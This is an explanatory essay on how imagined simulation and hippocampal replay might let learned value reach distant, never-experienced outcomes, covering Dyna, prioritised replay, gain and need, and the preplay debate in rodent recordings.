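# Imagined simulation as a way for learned value to reach distant outcomes

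## What problem would imagination solve for a brain that learns from reward?

Brains learn much of what is worth wanting from the rewards they receive, yet people often work for outcomes that have never rewarded them. For example, a seventeen-year-old student who has never been to sea wants to be a marine biologist. The training will take her about ten years, and she has tried none of the work it leads to, such as sampling or applying for grants. Natural selection can't have prepared her for the career either, since it shaped human brains long before the job existed. Still, she wants the career enough to choose this autumn's courses for it.

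Neuroscientists can explain fairly well how a brain comes to value what has already brought reward, but they are less sure how to explain the student's case. One proposal is that her brain simulates events on the ship or in the laboratory and learns from them roughly as it would from real ones. The algorithm behind this idea comes from machine learning, and the evidence comes from recordings in rats, brain scans and experiments on human choice.

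### Learning value one step at a time

An innate signal is a reaction, specified by the genome, that marks the present situation as good or bad. Examples are pain and, for a hungry animal, the taste of food. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2025) adds social contact and curiosity in humans, because very young children seek both even without any further benefit. The student's curiosity may therefore well be innate, although her interest in plankton surveys is not.

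A reward is the momentary signal of good or bad from which a brain learns. Innate signals supply the first rewards, and other things can then acquire worth through pairing. In one experiment that Rigoli recounts, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a drug that made the rats ill. The rats kept pressing a lever that produced only the cue, so they had come to want the cue itself. In another experiment, a tone came before the cue but never before food, and animals kept responding to the tone even after the experimenters had spoiled the food. Something can therefore acquire worth without being paired directly with an innate reward, but every link in these chains took real pairings.

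Value is the central quantity in reinforcement learning, the standard theory of this process. The value of a situation is the total reward expected from it onwards, with later rewards counting for less. This reduction, which grows with the wait, is called delay discounting. The simplest models multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, between zero and one, once for every step of waiting. If γ is 0.9 per year, a reward ten years away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward today.

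A learner rarely gets to wait for the whole total before it has to act again. The usual rule therefore updates value after a single step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, and r is the reward received in between. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner obtained (the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation) and what it expected. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves. Suppose a rat's estimate for a corridor is 2, the corridor leads without reward to a chamber worth 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The prediction error is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so with α at 0.1 the corridor's value rises to 2.25. Each such update is called a backup, and the method is called bootstrapping because it corrects one estimate using another.

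Brains appear to do something close to this. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) reviews evidence that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire briefly when a reward is better than predicted, pause when it is worse, and do not respond when it arrives exactly as predicted. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* describes how, with training, the burst moves from the reward, a drop of juice, to the earliest picture that predicts it. The fit isn't perfect. In the mice studied in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, the response to a predicted reward shrank within a single session while the response to the predictive odour took weeks to grow, whereas in simple versions of the theory the two change together.

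### What direct experience leaves out

The one-step rule is slow when reward comes late. Suppose ten steps lead to a reward of 1, every value starts at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first run, only the last step's value changes, rising to 0.5. On the second run, the value of the step before it rises for the first time. The starting point's value stays at zero for nine runs and rises to about 0.0004 on the tenth, when the correct value is 0.39. Ten runs are practical for a rat, which can finish them in a maze in a morning, but not for a person training as a marine biologist. Variants of the rule that carry credit back over many steps at once shorten the wait a good deal, but the learner must still have taken the steps that lead to the reward.

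The more serious difficulty is that the rule changes the value of a situation only when the learner is in it, so a situation she has never been in keeps its starting value. Generalisation helps a little. If the student loved rock pools as a child, some of that liking may spread to anything that resembles a rock pool. But it is hard to see how she could learn much this way about ten years of training, or about how much of the job she would spend at a desk.

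Animals can learn without reward. Once food is placed in a maze, rats that explored it earlier without food learn the route faster than rats new to the maze. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe this result and a stranger one, in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either plain or salty water when they had no need of salt. Experimenters later deprived the rats of salt and disconnected the lever, and those that had worked for salty water pressed harder than the others. They had learned what the lever produced and could use that knowledge when their needs changed.

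Such knowledge of what follows what is a world model, and it allows a second way of choosing. In model-free choice, the animal consults its stored values. This is quick, but when the worth of an outcome changes, the animal needs further experience to update those values. In model-based choice, the animal works out the consequences when it chooses, so it can change course as soon as it learns that the food at the end of the maze has gone bad. Dolan and Dayan describe a task that distinguishes the two in people. A first choice usually leads to one of two second stages and occasionally to the other. When the unusual route ends in a reward, a model-free chooser repeats the first choice, while a model-based chooser switches because the other option is more likely to lead back to that reward. People's behaviour fits a mixture of the two, with wide differences between individuals.

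The student could work out the value of her career in the model-based way only up to a point, because the calculation is so large. Three options at each of ten steps already make 59,049 possible paths, and she would have to repeat the calculation every time she made a choice. Errors in the model also accumulate with distance, as Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) point out in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*.

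A brain with a world model could imagine events in spare moments, apply the one-step rule to them as if they had happened, and store the result for quick use later. Lee and Jung (2025), in *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective*, suggest that the hippocampus does this. They note the similarity to Dyna, a scheme by the computer scientist Richard Sutton in which an agent learns from both real and generated experience. In principle, this would deal with both difficulties, because imagined runs take little effort and can pass through places the learner has never been.

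### The hippocampus and the imagined scene

The hippocampus is a structure deep in the temporal lobe, best known for its role in memory. In rats it contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022) explain in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* that these cells also fire when the rat is somewhere else, often in an order that traces a path.

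The human evidence began with people who had hippocampal damage. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* repeats an anecdote about the amnesic patient H.M., who was asked in 1992 what he would do the next day and replied "whatever is beneficial". *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) tested imagination formally. Five men with damage to both hippocampi and ten matched controls were asked to imagine and describe ten scenes. Some were commonplace, such as a beach or a pub, and three concerned the man's own possible future, such as the coming weekend. On a scale of richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5 and the controls 45.1. The patients' scenes were also less spatially coherent, averaging 0.10 on an index of spatial coherence against 3.68 for the controls, and several patients themselves complained that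 their scenes were fragmented.

Plain forgetting doesn't seem to explain this, since a printed card kept the scene's theme in view and the patients did not repeat themselves. A lack of raw material doesn't seem to explain it either, since one patient did no better when given photographs, sounds and smells to work with. But there were only five patients, the main scorer knew who the patients were, and one of them, P01, performed normally. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, report that P01 had lost half the volume of both hippocampi and that the remaining tissue was still active in a scanner, which may explain his performance. Some later studies of other patients found the deficit and others did not. The safest reading is that the hippocampus helps to assemble a coherent scene. These findings don't show that people use it to learn what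 to want.

### Three things called simulation

Researchers use the word "simulation" for at least three processes, and arguments in this field often slide from one to another.

In replay, a resting or sleeping brain reactivates the neural sequence for a path in a known environment. A path that took seconds to run is replayed in tens to hundreds of milliseconds, mostly during sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of synchronised hippocampal activity.

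Constructing a path never taken is different, because the cells fire in an order that matches no journey the animal has made. For instance, the sequence might trace a shortcut between two familiar arms of a maze, combining known parts in a new way.

In episodic simulation, a person imagines a specific event as if living through it. When the event lies in the person's own future, psychologists call this episodic future thinking. In experiments, episodic simulation is usually deliberate, and the person can report on it. It is also slow. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025), each imagined meeting lasted eight seconds.

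Comrie and colleagues use "imagination" broadly enough to cover all of these, but they are careful about what they conclude from the rat data. A sequence of place cell firing may occur without conscious imagery, and some sequences seem too fast for conscious thought. A sequence also may not refer to the future, because the same firing could represent a remembered run, a possible one, or one not tied to a particular time. Rat replay is therefore weak evidence about a student's daydream until someone shows how the two are related.

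### Rival explanations and four claims

The student's ambition is not itself evidence that she learned it by simulation, because a distant outcome could acquire value in at least two other ways.

One alternative to imagination is the successor representation, a learned map that predicts how often, and how soon, each situation leads to each of the others. A situation's value is then the sum of the rewards at the places it leads to, each weighted by how often and how soon the learner expects to visit, so the learner doesn't need to imagine the journey. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, showed how a brain could build such a map using the mechanisms of one-step learning. The map accounts well for the rats that explored without reward. It accounts less well for the student, because in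 its basic form it is learned from the learner's own travels, and she hasn't made any in that direction.

Verbal rules are the stronger rival to imagination in her case. Someone tells her that marine biology is a fine life, and she believes it. *Developmental Changes in Learning* describes how modellers treat such advice as a starting value above zero, set before any experience. Words can also work fast. In experiments reviewed in *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses*, people learned which of two cues came before a shock. When the experimenters announced that the cues had swapped, bodily signs of fear could switch to the other cue at once. Reasoning about what might happen also doesn't always require a vivid scene. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, found that patients with hippocampal damage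 could work out how events might have gone otherwise about as well as controls. De Luca, in a doctoral thesis, concluded from a case of amnesia that deciding about the future depends less on episodic memory than picturing it does.

Because these rival hypotheses exist, it matters exactly what an experiment supports. The imagination hypothesis contains four claims, each stronger than the last.

1. The brain generates sequences of events that are not happening at the time. Recordings from a resting rat can establish this without any sign that the rat's preferences have changed.
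2. These sequences change stored values. To show this an experiment has to find a later change in preference, and to rule out that the animal or person merely worked out the answer afresh when the choice came.
3. Events that the learner has never experienced change stored values too. Replay of a real path could do no more than spread a reward the animal has already had. An invented event has to bring some reward of its own, or borrow it from memory. Dabas and colleagues report a case in people, who came to prefer acquaintances with whom they had pictured unexpectedly pleasant meetings.
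4. The process reaches outcomes that are years away. The acquaintances in that experiment were people the participants already knew, and the imagined events were as modest as a birthday greeting. A career in marine biology is a long chain of mostly unfamiliar steps, and the student's model of the world could be wrong at any of them.

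## How can value be learned from events that did not happen?

Dyna can treat real and imagined events alike because the one-step rule needs only a place, the reward that followed and the next place. The agent can get these from experience or from its world model.

### Sutton's loop

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a loop that an artificial agent repeats for as long as it runs. The steps below are slightly simplified.

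1. The agent acts in the real world and registers the reward and the place where it ends up.
2. It updates the value of the place it has just left, using the prediction error.
3. It updates its world model, recording that this action in this place led to that reward and that next place.
4. It picks a place and an action to imagine, and takes the reward and the next place from the world model.
5. It updates the value of the imagined place by the same rule as in step 2. After repeating steps 4 and 5 as often as time allows, it acts again.

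The agent updates its world model only after a real event. Repeatedly imagining a corridor can therefore change how much the agent values walking down it, but not where the agent predicts it leads.

Because each imagined event is a single step, the agent can stop at any moment and keep what it has learned so far. Sutton points out that many one-step lookaheads eventually give the same result as a deep search through whole paths. The agent also does this work in advance, and *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes its behaviour as "fully reactive", meaning that no planning comes between perceiving a situation and responding to it. So Dyna uses a world model to train its values, but its choice of action is model-free.

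Sutton tested the loop in a maze of 54 squares, some of them blocked, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. He compared agents that imagined 0, 10 or 100 steps for every real one. All of them improved, but the agent with 100 imagined steps had generally found the best route by its fourth trip. It needed fewer trips because it learned about more of the maze from each one. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without imagination had learned only the last step before the goal, while the agent with 100 imagined steps already had directions for much of the maze. By the end of that trip, its directions would extend almost back to the start.

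### A corridor worked by hand

In an example small enough to work out on paper, an agent walks through a corridor of five places, from place 1 to place 5. Stepping out of place 5 brings a reward of 1 and ends the run. All values start at zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The learning rate is 1, so each backup replaces the old estimate.

As in the earlier ten-step example, the first real run changes only the value of the last place. Place 5 rises to 1 and the others stay at zero.

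Now the agent rests and works through the corridor backwards in imagination. Place 5 stays at 1. Place 4 leads to a place worth 1, so its value becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Place 3 leads to a place worth 0.9, so its value becomes 0.81, and two more backups give 0.729 for place 2 and 0.656 for place 1. All of these values are correct after only one real run.

If it had imagined the walk forwards instead, again updating each place from the next, only place 4 would have changed. Places 1, 2 and 3 would have stayed the same because the next place was still worth nothing when each was updated. A second real run would have had the same effect.

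| Place | After one real run | Then one backward sweep | Or one forward sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.656 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent needs four backups to give every place its correct value if it works backwards from place 4, sixteen if it keeps sweeping forwards, and twenty on average if it picks places at random.

Besides spreading a reward along a path the agent has already walked, imagination can join journeys the agent made separately. Suppose the agent once came through a side door into place 3, before the corridor held any reward, and went straight out again, so the door has a value of zero. After the backward sweep, a single imagined backup raises that value to 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, although the agent has never walked from the door to the reward.

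The student's case requires more than this, because her world model would have to include steps she has only read or heard about, and a reward at the end of them. Dyna would run on such a model as easily as on any other. It shows how an imagined reward could make this autumn's courses worth choosing, but it doesn't explain where the student would get the reward or the steps.

### Which event to imagine first

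Sutton's agent imagined steps at random, which wastes effort. After the first run through the corridor, four of the five possible backups would change nothing, and a person has far more events to choose from.

Prioritised sweeping, a computer science method from the early 1990s, ranks backups by surprise, meaning how much each would change a place's value. When the value of a place changes sharply, the agent lists the places that lead to it and backs them up in order, starting with the largest change. In the corridor this produces the backward sweep. In an open field, however, the method updates places in every direction, including ones the agent is unlikely to visit again. It also ranks a backup highly even if the backup would not change the agent's choices.

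In 2018 the neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a different ranking, in which the agent should first perform the backup that would add most to its future reward. They showed that the reward a backup would add is the product of two quantities, gain and need. *Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) later built on this theory.

Gain is how much better the agent's choice at a place becomes. To define it, let Q(s, a) be the stored value of taking action a at place s, and let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes that action there. Then:

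Gain = Σₐ [π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)] × Q_new(s, a)

In words, gain compares the agent's choices after the backup with its choices before, and judges both by the updated values. Need is how often the agent can expect to be at the place, with later visits counting for less:

Need = Σᵢ γⁱ × P(the agent is at s in i steps' time)

A backup changes a stored value at one place, so it can change the agent's choices only there. Each visit to that place then brings the same improvement, called the gain, and a visit i steps away counts for γⁱ of it. The total over all visits is therefore gain times need.

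Suppose a junction's left exit is worth 5 and its right exit 3, and an agent always takes the better one. If a backup raises the right exit to 6, the agent switches and gains 1 on every visit. If a backup instead lowers the left exit to 2, the agent also switches and gains 1, because the right exit is still worth 3. If a backup changes the left exit to 7 or 4, the agent still goes left and the gain is zero. If the agent expects to reach the junction once, two steps from now, the need is 0.81, and either of the backups that change its choice has a usefulness of 0.81.

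The theory predicts different sequences at different moments. After a surprising reward, gain determines the order. The agent has just found that its last step led to a reward, and a backup of that step makes the agent more likely to repeat it. Backups further away have no gain yet, because the places they lead to haven't changed in value. Once the agent has updated the place where the last step began, the step into that place has gain, then the step before it, so the sequence runs backwards. Need keeps the sequence narrow, because the agent expects to come back along roughly the same path.

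Before a run there is usually no new information, so gain differs little from place to place and the order depends mainly on need. Need is greatest at the agent's current place and decreases along the route it expects to take, so the sequence runs forwards. In the corridor, a forward sweep of one-step backups achieved very little. Mattar and Daw avoid this problem by letting the agent extend an imagined path one step at a time and update every action on it from the new end point. This kind of forward pass gives place 1 its value of 0.656 as soon as the imagined path reaches place 5.

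The theory was tested with a simulated agent on a straight track with a reward at each end, and in Sutton's maze. Before and after each run, the agent could perform twenty backups in order of usefulness. It learned faster than agents that replayed at random or not at all. The program had no rule about direction, but forward sequences came mostly before runs and backward ones mostly after, as in rats.

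The agent replayed differently after good and bad news. When the reward was four times its usual size on half of the runs, backward sequences became more frequent after the larger reward, while forward sequences hardly changed. When the reward was missing on half of the runs, backward sequences almost disappeared on those runs, because the track offered nothing better to do. When the track ended in a shock, however, the agent did replay the approach to it, because staying away was better than walking into it. Prioritised sweeping responds only to the size of a surprise, so it predicts neither the imbalance between good and bad news nor the contrast between a missing reward and a shock.

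Mattar and Daw say that their theory identifies the best memory to access but does not explain how a brain could find it. To calculate the gain of a backup, the agent must know how the backup would change its choices before deciding whether to perform it, and Mattar and Daw call this rule unrealistic. The ranking also ignores the possibility that one backup could set up a more useful one later.

The program is also limited in what it can imagine. It can combine steps into routes that the agent has never travelled, but it replays only individual steps that it treats as past experience. The researchers gave it a record of every possible step before the first run, reasoning that an animal could see the layout of such a simple maze. They expect the same scheme to work for other steps that an animal can infer, such as by sight. That is plausible for a gap in a wall, but the fourth year of a doctorate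 is harder to infer.

### Cheaper rules and unfamiliar worlds

Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, doubt that a brain could calculate gain at all. It would have to try out an update for every stored experience, record the benefit, and then replay the best one. But synapses change in response to neural activity, so a brain could hardly try out an update without altering itself. They propose a rule that avoids the trial updates:

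Priority = strength × similarity × (1 − inhibition)

The strength of an experience depends on how often the agent has had it and on the reward it brought. Similarity measures how close the experience is to the one just replayed, allowing for walls and other obstacles. Inhibition rises to 1 as soon as the agent replays an experience and then wears off, which keeps the sequence from repeating itself. The agent picks the next experience to replay at random, favoring those with higher priority.

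The direction of the sequence depends on how the agent measures similarity. In the reverse mode, it favours steps that end where the last replayed step began, which produces backward sequences. In the default mode, it favours steps that begin near that point. On a track, in an open field and in a maze, the agent learned almost as quickly in the reverse mode as Mattar and Daw's agent, and far more quickly than with random replay. In the default mode, it did only slightly better than with random replay, but in familiar surroundings its mixture of forward and backward sequences was closer to that seen in rats. Diekmann and Cheng therefore let their agent use the reverse mode more often after large prediction errors.

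Their result weakens the inference from the earlier simulations that rats calculate gain and need. Rats could produce many of the sequences that gain and need predict without calculating them, because steps that are frequent, rewarding and close to the last one are often the useful ones to replay.

Lee and Jung suggest that area CA3 of the hippocampus generates varied sequences regardless of their value. Each of its main neurons receives about 12,000 synapses from other CA3 neurons, so activity spreads easily from one to the next. In their proposal, the neighbouring area CA1, where value signals are stronger, then reinforces the sequences that lead to reward. They cite an experiment in which inactivating CA1 impaired value learning but inactivating CA3 did not. The CA3 result is hard to reconcile with Dyna, since an agent that loses its simulator should learn more slowly unless the task is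 easy enough to learn from direct experience. A Dyna backup can lower a value as well as raise it, whereas Lee and Jung mainly describe how high-value sequences are strengthened and leave open how negative values are handled.

None of this helps an agent decide whether to try something unfamiliar. Sutton met this problem in an early test, where he opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the longer route open. Two of his three agents kept to the route they knew and never found the shortcut. The third found it because it received a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time, and its imagined backups carried that bonus back to distant places. The bonus slightly lowered the agent's rate of reward before the shortcut opened.

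Antonov and Dayan replace the bonus with a calculation of what the agent could learn. Mattar and Daw assumed that the agent fully knew its world, so replay could only help it exploit what it already knew. In the extended theory, an imagined situation includes the beliefs the agent would have on reaching it, and gain and need are calculated for these belief states.

One of their examples has two slot machines. One pays out with a known probability of 0.51. The agent is very unsure of the other's probability, but its expected value is 0.50. If the agent considers only the next pull, it should choose the known machine. Now suppose that it will pull twice, discounts the second pull by 0.9, and considers every payout probability for the unknown machine equally likely. Two pulls of the known machine are worth 0.51 + 0.9 × 0.51, or about 0.97. If the agent tries the unknown machine and wins, its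 estimate for that machine rises to 0.67 and it pulls it again. If it loses, it switches to the known machine. This plan is worth 0.50 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.51), or about 1.03, so an agent that imagines both outcomes should try the unknown machine first.

In the same way, the student might value a summer on a survey boat for what it would teach her about the career, even if she expected to enjoy a summer at home slightly more. But the number of possible beliefs grows so quickly that Antonov and Dayan have to cut off their imagined sequences after a few steps.

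### Training values in advance or planning at the moment of choice

A Dyna agent simulates events to update its stored values, and the updates remain after the simulation ends. Model-based choice leaves the stored values unchanged.

*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that makes model-based choices. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is particularly important for behaviour in changing conditions. In the model, each neuron represents being at a certain place after a certain number of steps. One group of neurons covers the present, the next covers one step ahead, and so on. Neurons in successive groups excite each other if the agent can move between their places in one step, so the connections contain the map. Within a group, neurons for different places inhibit each other.

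To make a plan, the network receives the agent's present location and the reward available at each place and time. Its activity is diffuse at first and then settles on a connected path with a high total reward. In the settled state, the activity of the neuron for place i at d steps ahead is proportional to the product of three terms:

exp[βR(d, i)] × (activity at d − 1 for places that lead to i) × (activity at d + 1 for places that i leads to)

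Here R is the reward, and β sets how strongly reward counts. The first term draws the plan towards rewarding places, and the other two restrict it to moves the agent can make. The agent then takes the first step of the path, and the rest of the plan moves one group closer to the present. The network's connections do not change during any of these steps.

Jensen and colleagues compared their network with two other learners, one that stored values using the one-step rule and one that used a successor representation. The first succeeded only when the goal stayed in the same place from trial to trial. The second also succeeded when the goal changed between trials, but failed when the goal moved during a trial. The new network could intercept the moving goal, although it planned only six steps ahead in the main tests.

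One reviewer of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* objected that the network is given future rewards as inputs, which may already contain much of the planning. The objection matters for the student because part of her difficulty is working out what a year of fieldwork would be worth to her. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that existing recordings can't test the theory directly. They see it as complementary to Dyna, since stored values suit stable conditions and planning at the moment of choice suits changing ones.

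A forward replay sequence in a rat that is about to run could be training its stored values, planning its next move, or both, and a recording does not show which. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an agent that could either move (counted as 400 milliseconds) or pause (120 milliseconds) to imagine up to eight moves. The imagined moves changed the agent's ongoing activity, and so its next action, but not its connections. The agent tended to pause where 94 people in similar mazes also took longer to think, such as far from the goal, and its imagined paths resembled replay in rats.

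To tell whether a rat updates its stored values while resting or works out the answer when it chooses, an experimenter has to separate the two periods and disrupt each on its own. Suppose a rat learns that a corridor leads to an empty chamber. The experimenter later puts the rat straight into the chamber, where it now finds food, and then lets it rest somewhere else before it chooses between this corridor and another. If the rat updated its stored values while resting, it should prefer this corridor even when the experimenter prevents planning at the moment of choice, for instance by briefly silencing the prefrontal cortex. Blocking replay during the rest should remove the preference. If the rat instead works out the answer when it chooses, blocking replay during the rest should have little effect on the preference, while preventing planning at the choice should greatly reduce it.

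Jensen and colleagues suggest, however, that replay during rest may also teach the prefrontal network its map. A rat without replay might then choose badly because it no longer knew where the corridor led, so the experimenter would have to test that knowledge separately. Stronger evidence would come from individual replays. Mattar and Daw's theory predicts that when a resting rat replays the corridor, the neural signal for the corridor's value will change immediately, before the rat makes any choice, and that its later choice will reflect that change.

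## Does the hippocampus produce sequences the animal has never lived through?

Any such test requires statistics to recognise a replay. A resting rat's place cells fire in short bursts, and an experimenter has to decide whether the order of firing within a burst resembles a path through the maze or arose by chance. This is hardest to decide for paths the animal has never run, which are also the paths that matter most to the imagination hypothesis.

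### How researchers recognise a replay

*The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) describes the usual procedure, which in its simplest form has four steps.

1. While the rat runs along a track, the experimenters record dozens of place cells at once and list them by where on the track each one fires most.
2. While the rat rests or sleeps, they look for bursts, either by finding sharp-wave ripples or by finding moments when the cells together fire far more than usual.
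3. For each burst, they calculate a rank correlation between the order of firing and the order on the track. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
4. They shuffle the order of the cells at random, a hundred times or more, and recalculate the correlation each time. The burst counts as a replay only if its real correlation is more extreme than nearly all the shuffled ones.

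How much a burst can prove depends heavily on how many cells fire in it. Suppose five cells, A to E, fire in that order along a track, and in one burst they fire in the order A, C, B, D, E. The correlation between the two orders is 0.9. Five cells can fire in 120 different orders, and 10 of these match the track at least this well in one direction or the other. A random burst would therefore do as well about 8% of the time, which is too often for the usual 5% cut-off. With ten cells and one neighbouring pair swapped, only 20 of about 3.6 million orders would do as well.

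A more powerful method uses the activity of all the cells to estimate the rat's most probable position in each slice of about 10 milliseconds, then checks whether the estimates move steadily along the track. This method also needs shuffled data for comparison.

With these methods, researchers have found several kinds of replay. In forward replay, cells fire in the order the rat passed through the locations they represent, and in backward replay they fire in the opposite order. Remote replay traces a path somewhere other than the rat's current position, sometimes in another enclosure.

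Backward replay is, strictly speaking, a sequence the animal has never lived through. On a narrow track, most place cells fire only when the animal runs in one particular direction, so no run produces the reversed order. Still, the sequence contains no new places or connections, and a simple mechanism might produce it. Buhry, Azizi and Cheng (2011), in *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay*, describe a model in which place cells become gradually easier to excite during a ripple. Cells for the nearest places fire first, followed by cells for more distant ones, so the sequence runs backward when the animal is at the end of a run. Later recordings from inside single cells did not find the weak background input that this model requires, so the explanation is doubtful.

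A typical replay lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and is about twenty times faster than the run. Buhry and colleagues call this speed-up an artefact of comparing replay with the run. While a rat runs, its place cells already fire in quick sequences, lasting tens of milliseconds, within each cycle of a brain rhythm called theta. If replay copies those sequences, it may not speed anything up, and its pace is not evidence that the rat is moving quickly through imagined events.

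### New routes from familiar parts

In 2010, Gupta, van der Meer, Touretzky and Redish reported sequences for routes that no rat had run. Their rats always ran up the central stem of a figure-eight maze and then turned left or right at the top. IGERT's *Hippocampal Replay Isn't Just Rehearsal* describes one sequence that ran backwards along part of the maze towards the central stem and then forwards away from it. The rats had run along every segment but had never made that journey. According to the CMU Robotics Institute, when the rats had two routes, they replayed the less travelled one more often, which is hard to explain if replay only repeats the most practised memory.

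These sequences were new only in that they joined two familiar pieces. The join doesn't show that the rat was looking for a shortcut, because the simple replay rule of Diekmann and colleagues, which works without a goal, also constructs sequences the animal has never experienced.

In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015) looked for sequences through a place that rats had seen but not entered. Four rats ran twenty laps on the stem of a T-shaped track, where a transparent barrier at the top let them see the two arms but kept them out. The experimenters put food in one arm while the rats watched, and let them rest for at least an hour. They then removed the barrier, and the rats ran along both arms. The researchers needed this run to learn which cells fired where on the arms, and in what order. They recorded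 212 place cells in total, between 37 and 66 per rat, and searched the earlier rest periods for bursts in the same order.

| Path | When the rats rested | Bursts | Matching bursts | Share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baited arm | After seeing the food | 1,628 | 120 | 7.37% | 4.86% |
| Other arm | After seeing the food | 1,657 | 73 | 4.41% | 4.22% |
| Baited arm | Before seeing the track | 1,307 | 62 | 4.74% | 4.56% |
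| Stem | Before seeing the track | 1,773 | 73 | 4.12% | 4.08% |

Matches exceeded chance only for the baited arm, and only after the rats had seen food there. The result held in each rat separately, and differences in the number of cells or their firing rates did not explain it. But the effect is small. At the chance rate, 1,628 bursts would have produced about 79 matches, so seeing the food added about 41 across four rats. One rat contributed only nine matches in total.

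The reviewers of *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* asked the researchers to tone down their talk of constructed, desired paths. If the sequences represented a route to the food, we would expect them to run mostly forwards, but forward and backward sequences were about equally common. This is a good objection to the idea that the rats were planning a route. It has less force against Dyna-style learning, which is quickest when it runs backwards.

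Of the rat experiments in this group, this one comes closest to the student's situation. The rats had experienced food but had only seen the arm, and their hippocampus produced sequences that combined the two. When the barrier came down, all four rats turned first towards the baited arm. However, they had already shown more interest in that arm since it was baited, so their choice does not show whether the sequences affected value.

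### The dispute over preplay

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found no matching sequences before the rats had seen the track, but Dragoi and Tonegawa (2010) had reported such sequences in mice in *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies*. They recorded three mice running and resting on a familiar track, then removed a barrier and let the mice explore a new arm. Of the earlier bursts in which at least four of the new arm's cells had fired, 14.2% matched the order in which those cells later fired on the arm, compared with 3.2% expected by chance.

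Dragoi and Tonegawa tested whether the mice were just replaying the familiar track, which the new arm might resemble. Of the 75 matching bursts, 54 did not significantly match the order on the familiar track, and another 12 matched the new arm better. The researchers also recorded four mice that had never been on a linear track as they rested in a high-walled box from which they could not see one. In these mice, 16.1% of bursts matched the order in which the cells fired on the track the mice explored afterwards. Dragoi and Tonegawa (2013) later reported that resting rats had a distinct set of sequences for each of several new tracks.

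Dragoi and Tonegawa concluded that the hippocampus already has a stock of sequences before an experience, and that it uses some of them to represent a new place. On the older view, the hippocampus forms the sequence during the animal's first visit and replays it later.

In 2015, Silva, Feng and Foster reported evidence for the older view. They recorded many more cells, over a hundred at once in some sessions, while rats explored three new tracks. Before the first run, the cells fired in plenty of bursts while the rats rested, but the firing order was unrelated to the cells' order on the tracks. After the runs, the firing order in the bursts matched paths along the tracks. When the researchers gave the rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many synapses need in order to strengthen, the runs no longer led to such bursts, so the rats apparently had to learn the sequences.

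Dragoi and Tonegawa had attributed earlier failures to find preplay to insensitive methods and small samples. That explanation is weak for the study by Silva, Feng and Foster, which had more cells than Dragoi and Tonegawa's own. The larger number of cells did not hide the effect either. When Silva's team reduced its data to fifteen randomly chosen cells, the typical strength of the correlation across 8,310 bursts was 0.35, against 0.36 for shuffled data.

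Chance matches are common when only a few cells are involved. In one test, Dragoi and Tonegawa looked at bursts containing only cells that had been silent on the familiar track. Each of the 24 bursts had three cells, and in 16 of them the firing order perfectly matched the cells' order on the new arm. But three cells can fire in only six orders, and two of these count as perfect matches, one forwards and one backwards, so chance alone would give about 8 matches. Sixteen is significantly more, but it is still weak evidence about the order of a whole path.

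The choice of shuffle matters as much as the number of cells. Shuffling cell identities treats the cells as more independent than they are, and Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry warn in their review that this probably lets too many bursts pass the test. They suggest applying several kinds of shuffle and accepting only the bursts that pass all of them.

A related problem is that bursts from the same animal may not be independent. Suppose a mouse's resting hippocampus keeps firing the same few cells in the same order. That order will usually be unrelated to the next track, but if it happens to match, a hundred bursts will all look like preplay of that track. A test that treats those bursts as independent will give a tiny probability of chance, even though there was only one chance match. Dragoi and Tonegawa used a binomial test, which assumes independence, so their probability of less than 1 in 10³²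 is probably far too small. However, each of their four inexperienced mice showed the effect separately, which a single lucky match wouldn't explain.

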